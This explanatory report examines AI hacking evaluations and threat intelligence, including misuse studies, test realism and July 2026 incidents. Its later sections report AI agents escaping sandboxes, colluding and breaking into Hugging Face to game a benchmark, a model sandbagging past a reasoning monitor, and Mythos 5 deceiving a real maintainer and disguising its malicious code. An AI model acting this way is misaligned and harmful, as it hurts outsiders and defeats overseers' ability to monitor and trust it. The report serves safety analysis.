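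The Astra case is some evidence against the most cynical version of this objection, because OpenAI both declared that its own model had crossed the threshold and accepted a delay. It is weaker evidence about the second judgement, whether the safeguards were sufficient, because by then OpenAI had a finished product to sell. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety case for their models and whether each case is adequate, preferably under laws that are consistent across countries.

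The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, treats cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. It asks signatories to test a model themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

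The code also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Developers still write the criteria for "acceptable", so they could satisfy the testing requirements and keep a threshold as vague as "hardened". Unlike with a purely voluntary policy, though, a regulator receives the reasoning and can challenge it.

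## What do real attackers use AI for?

Tests and release thresholds concern what attackers could do with AI. AI companies also have records of what some attackers have done with it, because every request to a company-hosted model goes through that company's computers. The companies search these records for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and sometimes publish their findings. These reports are part of threat intelligence, the study of real attackers and their methods, which also draws on investigations of break-ins.

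### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated filters and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers chose these 832 because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to classify it. For each account, the researchers produced a summary, picked out the methods it described and matched them to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics at the time.

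| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, nearly always malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening or avoiding security software | 55% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most accounts appear in several rows because the median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare, and much less often to make decisions once they are inside a network. Only about 100 observations (0.7%) involved movement through networks.

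The classification doesn't cleanly separate preparing an attack from carrying one out. For example, an account whose user wrote code that could hide inside a legitimate program counted as using that technique, whether or not anyone ever ran the code. Some of the 56% in the third row may therefore have written data-stealing programs but not yet used them on anyone.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user, including their intentions and skill, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 on the actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

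Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. In principle, a change in who gets caught could explain all of it. Suppose Anthropic banned 50 riskier accounts and 100 low-risk ones in the first half, then 50 and 39 in the second because its filters had deterred casual misuse. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of riskier accounts stayed the same.

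The kinds of help people wanted are somewhat better evidence of a real change, because they don't depend on the score. Between the two halves, use of AI to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These modest shifts all point towards more work inside victims' networks.

### Why skill and range of techniques predicted little

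Investigators have traditionally judged how dangerous attackers are by their skill and by how many techniques they know. In Anthropic's data, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of its variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. The best single marker of a high score was using AI to move through a network. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

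An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest example. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

The campaign stood out for how much Claude did by itself. The attackers gave the model a general direction and built software around it that let it act as an agent. Claude then scanned for ways in, explored the networks it reached, used stolen credentials to get further and chose what to examine next without further instructions. It also adapted to unexpected systems and gathered tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final transfer of the data to the attackers' machine, which suggests that the attackers kept control of the most consequential decisions.

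Guru and colleagues point out that when they did their analysis, ATT&CK had no entries for an AI agent directing an attack in this way, so a list of techniques couldn't capture it. This is a good reason to test whole attack chains as well as single skills.

The statistical finding is less certain than the example. The correlations relate skill to Anthropic's score rather than to the damage victims suffered, and they come only from accounts that Anthropic noticed. If Anthropic were more likely to notice users who are plainly skilled or who get a lot of dangerous help from the model, the data would leave out unskilled users who get little help. The unskilled users who remained would mostly be dangerous, so skill would look like a worse guide to danger than it is among all attackers.

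The campaign's perfect score is also weak evidence, because the score is meant to be high when AI contributes a lot. The compromised targets are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how Anthropic awards points.

### Google's reports in 2026

Google has published a threat report every few months, and its description of attackers changed quickly over the year. In February, Google said that groups were using AI to research victims and build rapport with them, and that attackers were beginning to show interest in AI agents. This fits the Anthropic study well.

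Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, was similarly cautious and did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Its judgement is valuable because it is based on successful intrusions rather than on activity in AI accounts, although investigators can't always tell whether AI helped write a program they find on a victim's computer.

In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were moving towards industrial-scale use of AI, based on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Gemini models and Google's own research. The September edition described a second-quarter campaign in which attackers used AI agents to steal login details on a large scale. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, they planned, built and ran it in under six hours. SecurityBrief Asia noted that Google still called the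 overall change incremental, with no sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

By November, Google had announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (Mancini, 2026). Mancini reports that attackers had automated scanning software updates, working out which flaw an update fixed and building an attack on it, which put anyone slow to install the update at risk. Google said this part happened without human involvement. However, it thinks attackers have reached a stage in which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator, so its headline overstates how autonomous the attacks are.

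John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that these attacks exploited unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, but used no groundbreaking methods. This supports the earlier argument that AI can make attacks more common without new methods. Google's announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), presents the findings together with an AI defence product that Google sells, so the cases are better evidence that such attacks happen than of how often they happen.

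### OpenAI's reports and the work around an operation

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers propaganda rather than hacking, but it shows how mundane misuse can be. A Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the group use the models to create propaganda.

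Much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. If hacking groups also use AI for office work, it may save them a lot of time, which tests of hacking ability would not measure. The reports also show a limit of account records. OpenAI could read what the group told its superior about its success, but a group has reasons to exaggerate in such messages.

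### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) describes Binance's own investigation of an attack that took months, much of which depended on deceiving people. In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and got tampered software instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, they used a sham job interview to compromise another engineer's machine. In October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools as a step toward reaching two more engineers' computers.

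Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that only this last element of the theft was new. The other steps were familiar, and "none of it required a model", Segal told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal says people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have hardly asked what hackers can do with their victims' AI. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it benefits from concern about fake interviews, but the point about victims' AI doesn't particularly help its sales.

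24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier". His remark was general and didn't identify any step in which the thieves used AI of their own.

Segal is probably right that a skilled group could have done all this without its own model, but this group may still have used one. One of the hackers won an engineer's trust with personal photos and videos. Landymore raises the possibility that AI had fabricated them, and the published account doesn't establish whether it had. The theft is therefore poor evidence either way on whether AI made a difference to the attackers, though slightly better evidence that it made none.

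Most of the tests in the earlier sections give the attacker a model. These tests would not reveal that an assistant inside the victim's company can reach engineers' computers and will follow instructions from anyone who controls an employee's account. A red team hired by the company could find this if the agreed scope included the assistant.

After the theft, the thieves moved the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, but the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. That is about a fifth of the total. Tests of hacking ability don't measure whether attackers can keep what they steal.

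### Are the tests aimed at the wrong things?

Many tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and moving through networks, but most of the misuse Anthropic recorded was preparation. If 69% of attackers want help building tools and 6.5% want help moving through networks, a critic could reasonably say that testers seem to be prioritizing what few attackers want over what most want.

However, the low figure partly reflects what models could do at the time, because attackers don't keep using a model for work it does badly. During most of the year Anthropic studied, models were much more useful for writing code than for running an intrusion. The study period ended in March 2026, a month before any model completed all 32 steps of AISI's company network test. A test that covered only common uses would have missed the ability behind the November 2025 campaign until after somebody had used it.

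Frequency is also a poor measure of harm. Hundreds of accounts producing ordinary malicious software may do less damage than one that breaks into several governments' systems. Anthropic's data can't establish which kind of account did more harm, but the 54 accounts that moved through networks scored higher on average.

Later events mostly support the testers' choice of what to test. ExploitBench requires a model to build an exploit for a patched flaw, which is close to what Google says attackers had automated by November. The tests of network attacks also came before attackers used AI in this way, but not long before.

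The criticism is much stronger for evasion and deception. About 84% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used AI for evasion, more than for any other tactic, but Google DeepMind found that tests have often overlooked it. Deceiving people was central to the Binance theft, and Murray and colleagues couldn't find a suitable benchmark for it. Attackers already want help with both, so testers can fill these gaps without first predicting what attackers will want.

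### Who is missing from the record

Anthropic's figures cover only users of its own products. About 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, a tool for writing software, which probably helps explain why so many of them were writing software. Criminals who mainly want persuasive messages in another language may prefer a different product.

The figures also include only people Anthropic caught, and some activities are easier to catch than others. A request for ransomware is hard to mistake for anything else, while administrators connect from one machine to another every day. Accounts that developed tools outnumbered accounts that moved through networks by nearly 11 to 1. If Anthropic were three times as likely to catch the tool developers, the true ratio would be about 3.5 to 1. Outsiders can't work out the real detection rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how many attackers it missed.

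The study also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which favors attackers who do everything with Claude over those who ask it two careful questions. It therefore probably overstates how many techniques a typical attacker uses AI for. It may also miss careful professionals who split their work between several companies' models.

Anthropic designed the risk score, and Claude grades one of its components, the user's technical skill. Removing that component hardly changes the ranking of the accounts, so any errors in Claude's grading have little effect on it. But this check doesn't show whether the rest of the score measures danger well. Testing that would require comparing the scores with what happened to the victims, which Anthropic may not know in many cases.

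Investigations of break-ins start with the victim, so they can include attackers who are missing from an AI company's records because they never used its model. But *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that most attacks never become public and that many victims don't investigate deeply enough to find out whether AI was involved. It cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime gets reported to law enforcement. Google can sometimes compare its Gemini records with evidence from the same break-in, but few organisations have both kinds of evidence.

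### Why the record may get thinner

Attackers who download open-weight models and run them themselves leave no record with an AI company. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will move to such models if they become about as cost-effective as closed ones, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the first and third conditions seem likely to be met for many ordinary attacks. The second condition gives developers of closed models a trade-off, because stronger safeguards stop some attackers but push others to models the developers can't monitor.

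This could make the published figures misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose 100 attackers use a company's model and 30 of them are dangerous. A year later there are 130 attackers, 50 of them dangerous, but 40 of the dangerous ones now run their own models. The company sees 80 ordinary attackers and 10 dangerous ones. The dangerous share in its records has fallen from 30% to 11%, although the number of dangerous attackers has risen by two thirds.

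The move away from companies' models is far from complete. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. The increase suggests that criminals still want access to these models, though it might also mean that stolen accounts had become harder to get. Stolen accounts also make records of AI misuse less reliable, because the attacker's requests appear under an innocent customer's name. In one case, an attacker set up AI services inside a victim's cloud system, at the victim's expense.

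Other sources may not make up for the loss. Criminals can move their discussions of AI from open forums to private channels, and models may get better at removing the traces that investigators use to recognise them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes setting up more honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. A honeypot can record an agent's behaviour whichever model the agent runs on, but it can't record the preparation that made up most of Anthropic's data, because that happens before the attacker reaches any target.

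## Where do the tests differ from a real attack?

If more attackers move to models that nobody monitors, governments and developers will have to rely more on tests to judge the danger. But a test is easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others, so its result can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

### Which differences exaggerate the danger and which hide it?

On most ranges, nobody monitors the network, so a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. This exaggerates the danger to organisations that would notice and respond to an attack, but organisations vary enormously in how well they do so. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how a human red team from CISA attacked two American critical infrastructure organisations at the same time, using the same methods. At one, staff caught the first malicious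 file and took the affected machines offline within 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. The team gained full control of both organisations' Windows networks, despite the first one's quick response. An undefended range would have represented the second organisation fairly well.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that cover only attacks leave out any help AI gives defenders. This omission also makes the danger look larger.

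Test networks are usually small and tidy, with few or no users. This can make a test easier than a real attack, because the model has less to search, or harder, because it has few people to deceive, or none, as on Zero Energy. At one of the two organisations, CISA's team got in through a web application that still had its default passwords, then sent employees deceptive emails from an internal address. A range without employees can't test that kind of deception.

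Limits on time and computing make tests understate the danger from attackers who can keep going for longer. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 attack a simulated healthcare provider and government agency. After a first session of about four hours, it controlled 3 of 15 machines. After about 48 hours over several sessions, it had taken over both organisations' networks. A tester who stopped after four hours would have badly underestimated the model, though the extra time may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also tried different ways of organising the attacking agents.

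A test usually assigns the model one target, while a criminal can try hundreds of organisations, so even a low success rate can mean many victims. But a real target can be harder to break into, because the designers of most ranges plant a way in, and a real target may not have one that the attacker can find. Zero Energy had no planted route, though its models started inside a network that no security team was watching.

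Testers also have to obey the law, so they may miss routes that criminals would take, such as bribing an employee or switching off a working hospital's computers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, adds that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems, and shouldn't try to after recent failures to keep models contained. Testers also study some risks less because they have other priorities. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's cyber team had cut back on studies of deceptive emails because the risk was already well evidenced. If a report doesn't mention such emails, that doesn't mean they are harmless.

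In most tests of attack ability, the model works alone, as it did in OpenAI's expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, a person doing ordinary research on software flaws points the model at a part of the software they know well, asks it to develop their ideas and stops it from following dead ends. A skilled group of attackers could do the same and also use its own tools and stolen passwords, so tests of the model working alone understate the danger such a group poses.

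A puzzle ends when the model finds the hidden data, but a thief still has to get the data out, avoid detection and get paid. Ghanem points out that most puzzles don't test whether the model can get the data out, and Ghanem would probably look at evasion first. Leaving out these steps exaggerates the danger of crimes that depend on them. The omission matters less if the attacker only wants to wipe the machines.

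These effects don't reliably cancel out, because their size depends on the attacker and the victim. The same test could greatly overstate what a lone criminal could do to a bank and understate what a well-funded team could do to a small water company.

| Feature of most tests | How the danger looks | When the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches the network, and alarms cost nothing | Larger | The victim ignores its alarms |
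| Small, tidy network without users | Larger or smaller | The real network is small and simple too |
| Limited time and computing | Smaller | The attacker is poor or in a hurry |
| One assigned target | Smaller | The attacker wants one particular victim |
| Testers obey legal and ethical limits | Smaller | The attack is purely technical |
| AI works alone | Smaller | The attacker has no skill, tools or stolen access to add |
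| The test ends at the break-in | Larger | The attacker only wants to destroy data |

### Ability, adoption and impact

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability alone isn't enough to judge risk. An ordinary risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. A hacking test identifies one thing that could go wrong and gives some evidence of how often it will happen, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works.

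The rest of that answer depends on whether attackers choose to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think this is more likely if the model saves a lot of money, allows attacks on many more victims at once, needs little skill, or evades defences at least as well as existing methods. The impact depends on who uses it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before. A model with a high score may add little risk if attackers have no reason to use it, or if it gives little help to those who do.

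Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported attacks in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models could write convincing emails cheaply. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails had probably not been holding scammers back. Some scammers may not even want convincing emails. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some deliberately write implausible ones so that only the most gullible people reply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

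Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their argument to attackers who ask a chatbot for help with small technical tasks. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model accepted at least 90% of the requests, and the share of correct answers ranged from 33% to 55%. They judged the risk to be only moderate, because the help sped up known methods but didn't make attacks much cheaper, allow them on a much larger scale or let complete beginners carry out a whole attack.

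Tests still mostly measure ability, although testers now also run uplift trials and sometimes report what a successful attack costs, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for.

Later evidence supports their second premise, that adoption is a separate question. Models could complete a whole attack on a simulated network by April 2026, but in November Google was still describing real attacks with at least one human operator. Three of the four reasons for adoption have become much stronger since the paper appeared. Open-weight models have made attempts very cheap, attackers have automated the exploitation of newly patched flaws, and Sperisen and colleagues think that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do work that beginners couldn't do in 2025. It is less clear whether the fourth reason, evasion, has become stronger. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion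 tasks, compared with 100% on Irregular's other single-skill tasks.

There is less evidence about impact. The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows that at least one group capable of serious harm has adopted AI. But a year later Google still reported no groundbreaking methods, and investigators often can't tell whether an attack involved AI. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep impact separate from test scores, but it also makes the third premise the hardest to apply.

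Lukošiūtė and Swanda's early judgement of moderate risk was reasonable for the chatbots it covered. RAND's trial supports it, since even somewhat newer chatbots hardly helped people complete the harder attacks. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also said they would be more worried by a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or by openly available tools that automate the work of a ransomware attack after the break-in. Open-weight models are now much better at hacking, users can often remove their refusals, and Kimi K3 once completed AISI's 32-step range, which begins after the break-in. By these criteria the risk is now higher than when they called it moderate, but they gave no scale for measuring the increase.

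Critics could object that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. The speed of change since they wrote strengthens the objection, because testers who wait for signs of adoption get very little warning.

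CSIS proposes a middle approach that resembles Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis but starts from a specific attacker and harm. Testers would also ask whether the same ability helps defenders. This approach still tests ability, but its results are easier to connect to risk.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a test because the model may behave differently than it would in real use. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

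Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model had mentioned one, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This is fairly good evidence that test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but the check covers only suspicions that a model writes down.

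Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI had a similar difficulty with simulated hacking tasks. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked forbidden targets only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore look safer than it is, because it behaves well for an examiner, or more dangerous, because it treats the exercise as a game.

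The main worry in tests of ability is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought detected the underperformance on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor detected no underperformance on a set of software tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

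Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that it would hide its ability without being told to. But Kovacs reports that Astra quietly underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks, which suggests that the worry isn't purely hypothetical. AISI also found that Astra has abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but didn't directly test whether the model does so.

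Testers can correct for refusals because they can see them. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, counting refusals as correct answers raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, which gives a cautious upper bound. When a wrong answer might be deliberate, testers can't make the same correction without counting every wrong answer as correct.

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is a reason to doubt low scores. It can't produce a false success, so it doesn't cast doubt on Astra's strong hacking results. OpenAI already calls its ability scores a lower bound. If a future model scored just below a capability threshold, its developer would also need some evidence that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose.

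### Putting defenders on the range

The most direct way to make a range more realistic is to add a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Opus 4.6 attack the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender, which was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. The defender had administrators' passwords and, on the two more realistic networks, complete documentation and a 30-minute head start.

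| Simulated network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | Attacker took 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours | 6 of 13 in 12 hours | 11 of 13 in 5 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | Both taken over in about 48 hours | 0 of 15 in 7 hours | 0 of 15 in 5 hours |

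The zeros in the first two rows come from defenders that covered every machine. A defender on a single machine achieved little, because the attacker went round it through an identical neighbouring machine. The attacker still took 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one. The paper's summary gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0–55%, but that range leaves out these weaker defences and the smaller model's failure at the technology company.

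Even the perfect scores overstate how well the defense worked. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that they made every server unreachable. In a real hospital, this would have stopped the intruder but also prevented patients from booking appointments. The simulated network had no users, so the test counted the result as a complete success.

The last row also makes the defenders look more effective than they were. The researchers ended the runs with defenders after five to seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. Even without a defender, the attacker had controlled only 3 machines after four hours. Opus 4.6 did detect the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But the smaller model mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own machine, and the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other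 protections.

The results from the technology company are better evidence that an active defender matters. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attack took nearly three times as long and reached fewer machines. The attacker still took control of the company's accounts. The defender had changed the account passwords, but the new ones were recorded in the monitoring system, which still had its factory passwords. The smaller model locked itself out after four hours. The four defended results on the two more realistic networks each come from a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often. Some of the researchers also work for the company that supplied those two networks and sells such exercises.

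Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a test with AI defenders won't become too easy, because better models improve the defenders as well as the attackers. But scores from such a test are hard to compare over time. If both sides improve equally, the attacker's score stays the same while the danger to organisations without a good defender grows. Testers could keep an old defender for comparison, but new models would eventually beat it every time.

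AI defenders cost between about $1 and $63 per session on the networks of 6 and 30 machines, and testers can reset them after every run. Human defenders cost far more, and after one exercise they know what to look for, so the same team can't face the same attack twice under the same conditions. Sperisen and colleagues warn that results also depend on how skilled the defenders are. If a model always got past half of all security teams and never got past the other half, twenty runs against one team would give a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Testers would need many teams to find the overall rate of 50%.

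*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares automated defenders with five people experienced in analysing logs, using a cyber range with simulated users. Three of the five faced one version of an automated attacker and two faced the other, too few to establish how well people do. The five could use only one monitoring screen and a form with a fixed list of actions. These restrictions made their task easier to compare with the software's but less like a real job, where they could phone a colleague or investigate a machine themselves.

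Realistic test environments are hard to build and run, even without defenders. Ghanem says that AISI runs full virtual machines on its own powerful servers because the lighter set-ups used for puzzles make it hard to include several operating systems or realistic monitoring. Complicated environments also break more often. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that 8 of 10 runs with Opus 4.5 on one commercial training network ended early because connections dropped or tools froze. The network's provider had also withdrawn a service in which attackers and defenders competed live, so nobody can now repeat the earlier research that used it.

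Testers can copy a real network instead of inventing a realistic one. AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. Its staff found and fixed several real problems. The copy was as complex as a working system, and testing on it didn't put the live platform at risk. But the findings apply to only one organisation's platform, and outsiders can't check them because they don't have access to it. Unless AISI kept the old version, later models will be tested on a platform without those mistakes.

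## What happens when a realistic test reaches outsiders?

In July 2026, models in two hacking tests attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The incidents are easy to confuse because they happened within weeks of each other and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in both. OpenAI had tried and failed to keep the models in its test off the internet, while AISI had deliberately given the models in its test internet access.

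### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes without internet access. They bypassed these controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. An unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

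About 1,200 agents used the message system between 7 and 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

None of this improved the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether a model used the intended flaw, and they kept attacking to get past that check. OpenAI's own version of the scoring program didn't include the check.

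Very hard tasks contributed a lot to the incident. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Some agents refused to join in. One agent recognised that its task didn't cover attacking Hugging Face and paused, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead.

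OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, quotes the company's technical report as saying that an alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but that they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. When testing resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought of many models in training, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

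Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that the defenders first turned to a leading American model, but its safeguards hindered their work, and they then used an open-weight Chinese model. This is a real example of the wrong refusals described earlier, and it happened while the defenders were responding to an attack.

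### AISI's test with internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No model escaped its sandbox, but in 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

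| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software it relies on. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

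The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left behind. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that Mythos 5 was more inclined to leave the range, but a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a fresh test.

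AISI lists several causes. The agents kept looking for new routes when the intended one failed. The task was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI had no real-time monitoring for the test, so it discovered the activity only on 28 July, through its general security monitoring, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't tell them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the intended scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

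AISI had recent reasons to be more careful. On 21 July, it reported that models had cheated by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack the same day, four days before AISI's test began. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

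### Did Mythos 5 know that the people were real?

In August, AISI couldn't tell when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The incident would be mainly a failure of the test set-up if the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, but if it knew otherwise, it was willing to deceive a real person to finish a puzzle.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to study this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

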